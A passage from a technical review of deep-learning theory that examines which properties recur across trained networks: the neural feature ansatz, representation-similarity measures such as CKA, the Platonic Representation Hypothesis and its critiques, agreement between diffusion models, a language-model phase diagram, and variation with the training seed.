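The right exponent depends on depth, at least in linear networks. Suppose a mode has the same strength w in each of L layers. The output responds to that mode with strength w^L, which contributes w^(2L) to G, while W₁ᵀW₁ contains w², so W₁ᵀW₁ matches G^α when α = 1/L. Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, prove this for infinitely small training steps and balanced starting weights, where "balanced" means that the conserved quantity W_l W_lᵀ − W_(l+1)ᵀ W_(l+1) is zero. With weight decay, an unbalanced network approaches the same relation as it trains.

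Nonlinear networks can violate the law. Tansley and colleagues give the example of a ReLU network that adds the positive parts of its two inputs, whose signs are random and independent. W₁ᵀW₁ is the identity matrix, while G has ½ on its diagonal and ¼ elsewhere, and no power of G is proportional to the identity. The Pearson correlation between the entries of the two matrices is still exactly 1, because it ignores any constant added to every entry. High correlations like those in the original experiments are therefore weaker evidence for the law than they seem. Cosine similarity, a related score, was already 0.915 before training in one of Tansley and colleagues' linear networks, and rose to 1.000 afterwards.

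Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, looked for a relation that has to hold. When training with weight decay of strength λ has converged, the total gradient is zero, so λW equals minus the average gradient of the loss with respect to W. Multiplying both sides by Wᵀ gives

WᵀW = −(1/λ) × average over x of ∇ₕℓ hᵀ

where h is the input to the layer and ℓ is the loss on example x. This relation applies to any layer and has no exponent to choose. Boix-Adsera and colleagues also constructed a dataset on which it matched the trained weights with a cosine similarity of 0.994, while the ansatz scored below 0.068.

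But the exact relation mostly restates that training has finished, and its correlation with the weights was low for most of training. The ansatz is less exact but more informative, since it connects the weights to what the network computes. Radhakrishnan and colleagues built a learning method based on the ansatz that repeatedly fits a kernel and uses G to decide which input directions to amplify. In Boix-Adsera and colleagues' experiments on 120 tabular datasets, this raised average accuracy from 83.7% to 85.1%. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) reports that the same method reproduces grokking on modular arithmetic without a neural network.

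### Comparing two representations

Two networks can have different widths, and their neurons come in no particular order, so one can't compare them by subtracting one network's vectors from the other's. Most similarity measures instead use the same n inputs for both networks and compare how the vectors for those inputs relate to each other within each network. The most widely used is centred kernel alignment, which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) introduced for comparing networks.

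Let X and Y hold the two networks' vectors, one row per input, after subtracting each network's average vector. The tables K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ then contain the dot product of every pair of inputs in each network, and

CKA = (sum of KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ) / √(sum of Kᵢⱼ² × sum of Lᵢⱼ²)

with all sums over pairs i, j. It is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, and it runs from 0 to 1. Rotating either network's vectors, or multiplying all of them by the same number, leaves it unchanged.

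Measures based on canonical correlation analysis also ignore stretching along one direction, as *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) explains. Mutual nearest neighbours compares only which inputs lie close together. For each input, it finds the k nearest other inputs in each network and calculates what fraction of these neighbours the two networks share.

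Suppose one network places four inputs at (±2, ±1), the corners of a rectangle, and another network stretches the second coordinate tenfold, to (±2, ±10). Canonical correlation gives a similarity of 1, because a linear map turns one rectangle into the other. CKA gives 0.28. The overlap of nearest neighbours is 0, because each corner's nearest neighbour is the one above or below it in the first network and the one beside it in the second. All three values are correct, so a claim that two networks have similar representations means little unless the measure is specified.

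### Vision models and language models

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and others proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that networks converge on a shared statistical model of the world as they become more capable. They gave images to vision models and the matching captions to language models, and found that better models agreed more about which items were similar. The highest overlap of nearest neighbours was only about 0.16, but chance would give 0.01, because they compared ten neighbours among a thousand inputs.

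Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two reasons why larger models can seem more alike than they are. First, CKA rises with width even when representations are unrelated. For unrelated random vectors of width d, measured on n inputs, it is about d/(n + d). With 1,000 inputs, that is 0.09 at a width of 100 and 0.80 at a width of 4,000. The expected overlap of k nearest neighbours, by contrast, is k/(n − 1) at any width. Second, researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper models have more chances of a high score. There are 144 comparisons between two 12-layer models and 2,304 between two 48-layer models.

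Their remedy is to shuffle the pairs, so that each image goes with the wrong caption, and repeat the whole calculation many times, including the search for the best layers. They take a high percentile of the shuffled scores as a threshold, c. The calibrated score for a real score T is then (T − c)/(1 − c), or 0 if T is below c. For example, a raw CKA of 0.85 with a threshold of 0.80 and a raw CKA of 0.29 with a threshold of 0.05 both give a calibrated score of about 0.25.

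After calibration, the convergence that CKA and similar measures had shown largely disappeared. The networks still agreed on which inputs were nearest neighbours, but not on the distances to those neighbours. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a narrower hypothesis, that networks converge on which inputs are near each other.

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) object that this comparison changes two things at once. Nearest-neighbour measures are local and ignore exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. They added a global measure that ignores exact distances. For each network, they linked all the inputs into a single tree with the smallest possible total length, then counted how many links the two trees shared. This overlap also tended to grow with model size. When they gave shared links less credit if their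 distances differed between the networks, the trend weakened for both the local and global measures. At the strictest setting, a 10% difference in distance removes almost all the credit for a shared link.

The result is good evidence that distances matter more than scale. It is weaker evidence for global agreement, because such a tree always links each point to its nearest neighbour. At least half of its links are therefore local, and some of the overlap would follow from the agreement that Gröger and colleagues had already found. The two groups agree that a prediction about which inputs lie close together is more likely to hold across networks than a prediction of exact distances, and this point is more useful for a theory.

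### The same noise and the same picture

Diffusion models agree in a much more literal sense. They learn to remove noise from images, and generate a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing the noise in small steps. If the procedure adds no further randomness, the starting noise determines the picture.

In 2023 Zahra Kadkhodaie and others trained two diffusion models on sets of face photographs with no picture in common. With few training images, each network reproduced pictures from its own set. With about 100,000 images each, the two networks turned the same noise into nearly identical faces, which were in neither training set. Huijie Zhang and others found similar agreement between diffusion models with different architectures and training procedures.

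The task explains part of this agreement. A network that minimises the squared error should output the average of all the clean images a noisy image could have come from, weighted by their probability. For a given population of images there is only one such function, so two networks that come close to it will generate the same pictures. But with a finite training set, the function with the lowest possible training loss reproduces the training images, which were different for the two networks, so minimising the training loss alone would not make them agree. They must therefore also have generalised from their training images in similar ways.

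The diffusion models are an exception to the idea that only averages recur, because they agreed almost pixel by pixel. The Pythia models trained with different seeds had similar accuracy but disagreed about many individual answers. One possible reason for the difference is that a multiple-choice test records only the top answer, so a tiny change in probability can change the result when two choices are nearly tied. A small change in a denoiser usually changes the picture only slightly.

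### Eight language models on one map

A group of physicists has tried to summarise a language model's representations with just two numbers per layer. Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, fed 96 long documents through each model. For each document, let δ be the difference between its average token vector and the average for the other documents, and let C be the covariance matrix of its own token vectors. The two coordinates are

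u = |δ|² / √tr(C²)

d_C = (tr C)² / tr(C²)

The first, document distinguishability, measures how far a document is from the others relative to the variation within it. The second, document dimension (d_C), counts the directions in which the document's tokens vary. If the variance is equal in k directions and zero in the rest, d_C is k. Rotating or rescaling the vectors changes neither number, so models of different widths can be plotted together.

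Each layer of a model gives a point, and the points trace a path. Song and colleagues compared eight trained models from five families with 156 untrained networks, made by replacing the weights inside the trained models' layers with random numbers. The trained models entered a small central region about a tenth of the way through their layers and stayed there, ending around u = 1.08 and d_C = 117. At that point, two tokens from the same document have an average cosine similarity of about 0.09. Of the untrained networks, 58 drifted towards a state in which a document's tokens became nearly identical, and 90 towards one in which documents were hard to tell apart. Most of the other eight ended in the central region.

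Song and colleagues measured the spread using each network's typical position in the second half of its layers, with both coordinates expressed as base-10 logarithms. The root-mean-square distance from the group's centre was 0.085 for the trained models, or a factor of about 1.2. For three groups of untrained networks, each with one type and scale of random weights, it was 0.28, 1.25 and 1.38, or factors of about 2, 18 and 24. The trained models' closeness is surprising because they had different sizes and training data.

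Eight models are still very few. If they were a random sample of all trained language models, finding none outside the region would be compatible with up to 31% of models lying outside it, at the usual 95% level. But the sample isn't random, since five of the eight are Qwen models from one company, and counting each family once raises that limit to 45%. Song and colleagues also drew the region's boundary around the trained models' own points, which partly explains why all eight lie inside, so the models' narrow spread is a stronger result than their all being in the region.

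A ninth trained model, Pythia-1.4B, ended at u = 0.63 and d_C = 27. Its distance from the centre of the other eight is about 0.68, eight times their spread. Much of this gap may be due to input length, since Pythia can process only 2,048 tokens at a time, while the others processed 16,384 tokens of each document. Measuring all nine on the same 2,048 tokens would show how much.

Song and colleagues also followed Pythia through training. The share of its later layers' points inside the region jumped from almost none at step 256 to the vast majority at step 512, which they interpret as a phase transition. There was no checkpoint in between, so the change could have been gradual over those 256 steps. At step 0, before any training, 89% of the points were also inside the region, so position alone can't identify a trained model. The researchers also had to measure how the points move from one layer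 to the next. This movement depends partly on the previous movement in untrained networks, but hardly at all in trained ones.

The map separates trained from untrained networks well, but the study doesn't test whether it can separate a good language model from a mediocre one.

### What changes with the seed

Repeating a training run with only the seed changed is the most direct way to find out what varies. Thibault Sellam and others did this for the language model BERT, releasing 25 copies called MultiBERTs, and Biderman and colleagues cite their work as evidence that even high-level findings can depend on the seed. In the fifty Pythia runs described earlier, individual answers also varied with the seed, as did the course of training in two runs. A later collection, DataDecide (2025), covers 25 training datasets with three seeds each. Comparing two datasets using models with 150 million weights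 correctly predicted which would be better for a model with 1 billion about 80% of the time, so the order of the datasets is fairly stable even if the individual models are not.

Seeds matter most near the point where an ability appears. Biderman and colleagues describe work by Zhao and others in which runs near such a threshold fell into distinct clusters instead of scattering around an average. Other studies link such clusters to separate low-loss regions of weight space and to different internal mechanisms. The average is then misleading, because if half the runs score 10% on a test and half score 90%, no run scores near the average of 50%. A theory would have to predict the clusters and the chance that a run lands in each.

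Sometimes the variation comes from the measuring instrument. Sparse autoencoders, which are used to find features, are themselves small trained networks. Paulo and Belrose trained several on the same layer of the same language model, Llama 3 8B, changing only the autoencoder's seed, and found that only about 30% of the features were shared. The language model was identical each time, so this result isn't evidence about whether language models differ. Regnault looked for the same kind of failure in thermometers. A list of such features is a poor observable until someone shows which features survive a change of seed.

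Circuits are more stable when researchers describe them by what they do, as Tigges and colleagues showed across checkpoints and model sizes. But most circuit studies examine a single model, and Biderman and colleagues note that researchers usually don't know whether a circuit in GPT-2 Small also exists in GPT-2 Medium or in a copy trained with another seed.

Architecture also affects how similar networks' representations are. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* compared recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, on three simple tasks. Their representations clustered by architecture, whether the comparison used CKA or canonical correlation. The effect of the kind of data has been studied less. Most language models learn from text that is at least 90% English, and Biderman and colleagues cite evidence that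 models trained in exactly the same way learn some languages more easily than others. A regularity found in English models may therefore not hold for language models in general.

### What is stable, and over what range

Stable regularities exist, but each holds only within a limited range. The table lists the main ones from this section and from the repeated Pythia runs.

| What recurs | Level of description | Where researchers have found it | What varies, or where it fails |
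|---|---|---|---|
| Neural collapse | Class averages in the last hidden layer | Seven image datasets, three architectures | Hard datasets, unequal classes, test images, language models |
| Division of variance | Shares of the variance in a late layer | 13 of 14 language models, 70 million to 6.9 billion weights | GPT-2 XL |
| Neural feature ansatz | Main directions of a layer's weights | 121 tabular tasks and several image tasks | Exponent varies with depth; fails in some ReLU networks |
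| Nearest neighbours | Which inputs lie close together | Vision, video and language models | Exact distances |
| Generated images | Whole outputs | Diffusion models with different data or architectures | Small training sets |
| Position on the phase diagram | Two numbers per layer | Eight language models from five families | Pythia-1.4B, measured on shorter texts |
| Course of accuracy | Average over many questions | 48 of 50 Pythia runs | Individual answers |
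| Circuits | Function of each mechanism | Checkpoints and sizes of language models | The neurons that carry it out |

Some of this agreement may arise because developers copy one another's architectures and train on much the same web text. Simon and colleagues, who count universal behaviour as one of their five lines of evidence for a theory, say that it has appeared increasingly as practitioners converged on best practices. To find out whether networks would still agree without these shared choices, someone would have to train networks that depart from common practice and still perform well.

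Coarse descriptions recur more often than fine ones, but coarseness doesn't fully explain this. A diffusion model's picture includes every pixel and still recurs, while the path norm is a single number and changed a millionfold with the optimiser. How tightly the task and the training rule determine a quantity may matter more. An ideal denoiser is unique for a given population of images, and with equal-sized classes and weight decay the loss is lowest at a regular simplex, but the loss doesn't determine which neuron does which job. If this is right, a theorist could often guess whether an observable will recur before anyone trains a second network, by asking how many of its values are compatible with the same low loss.
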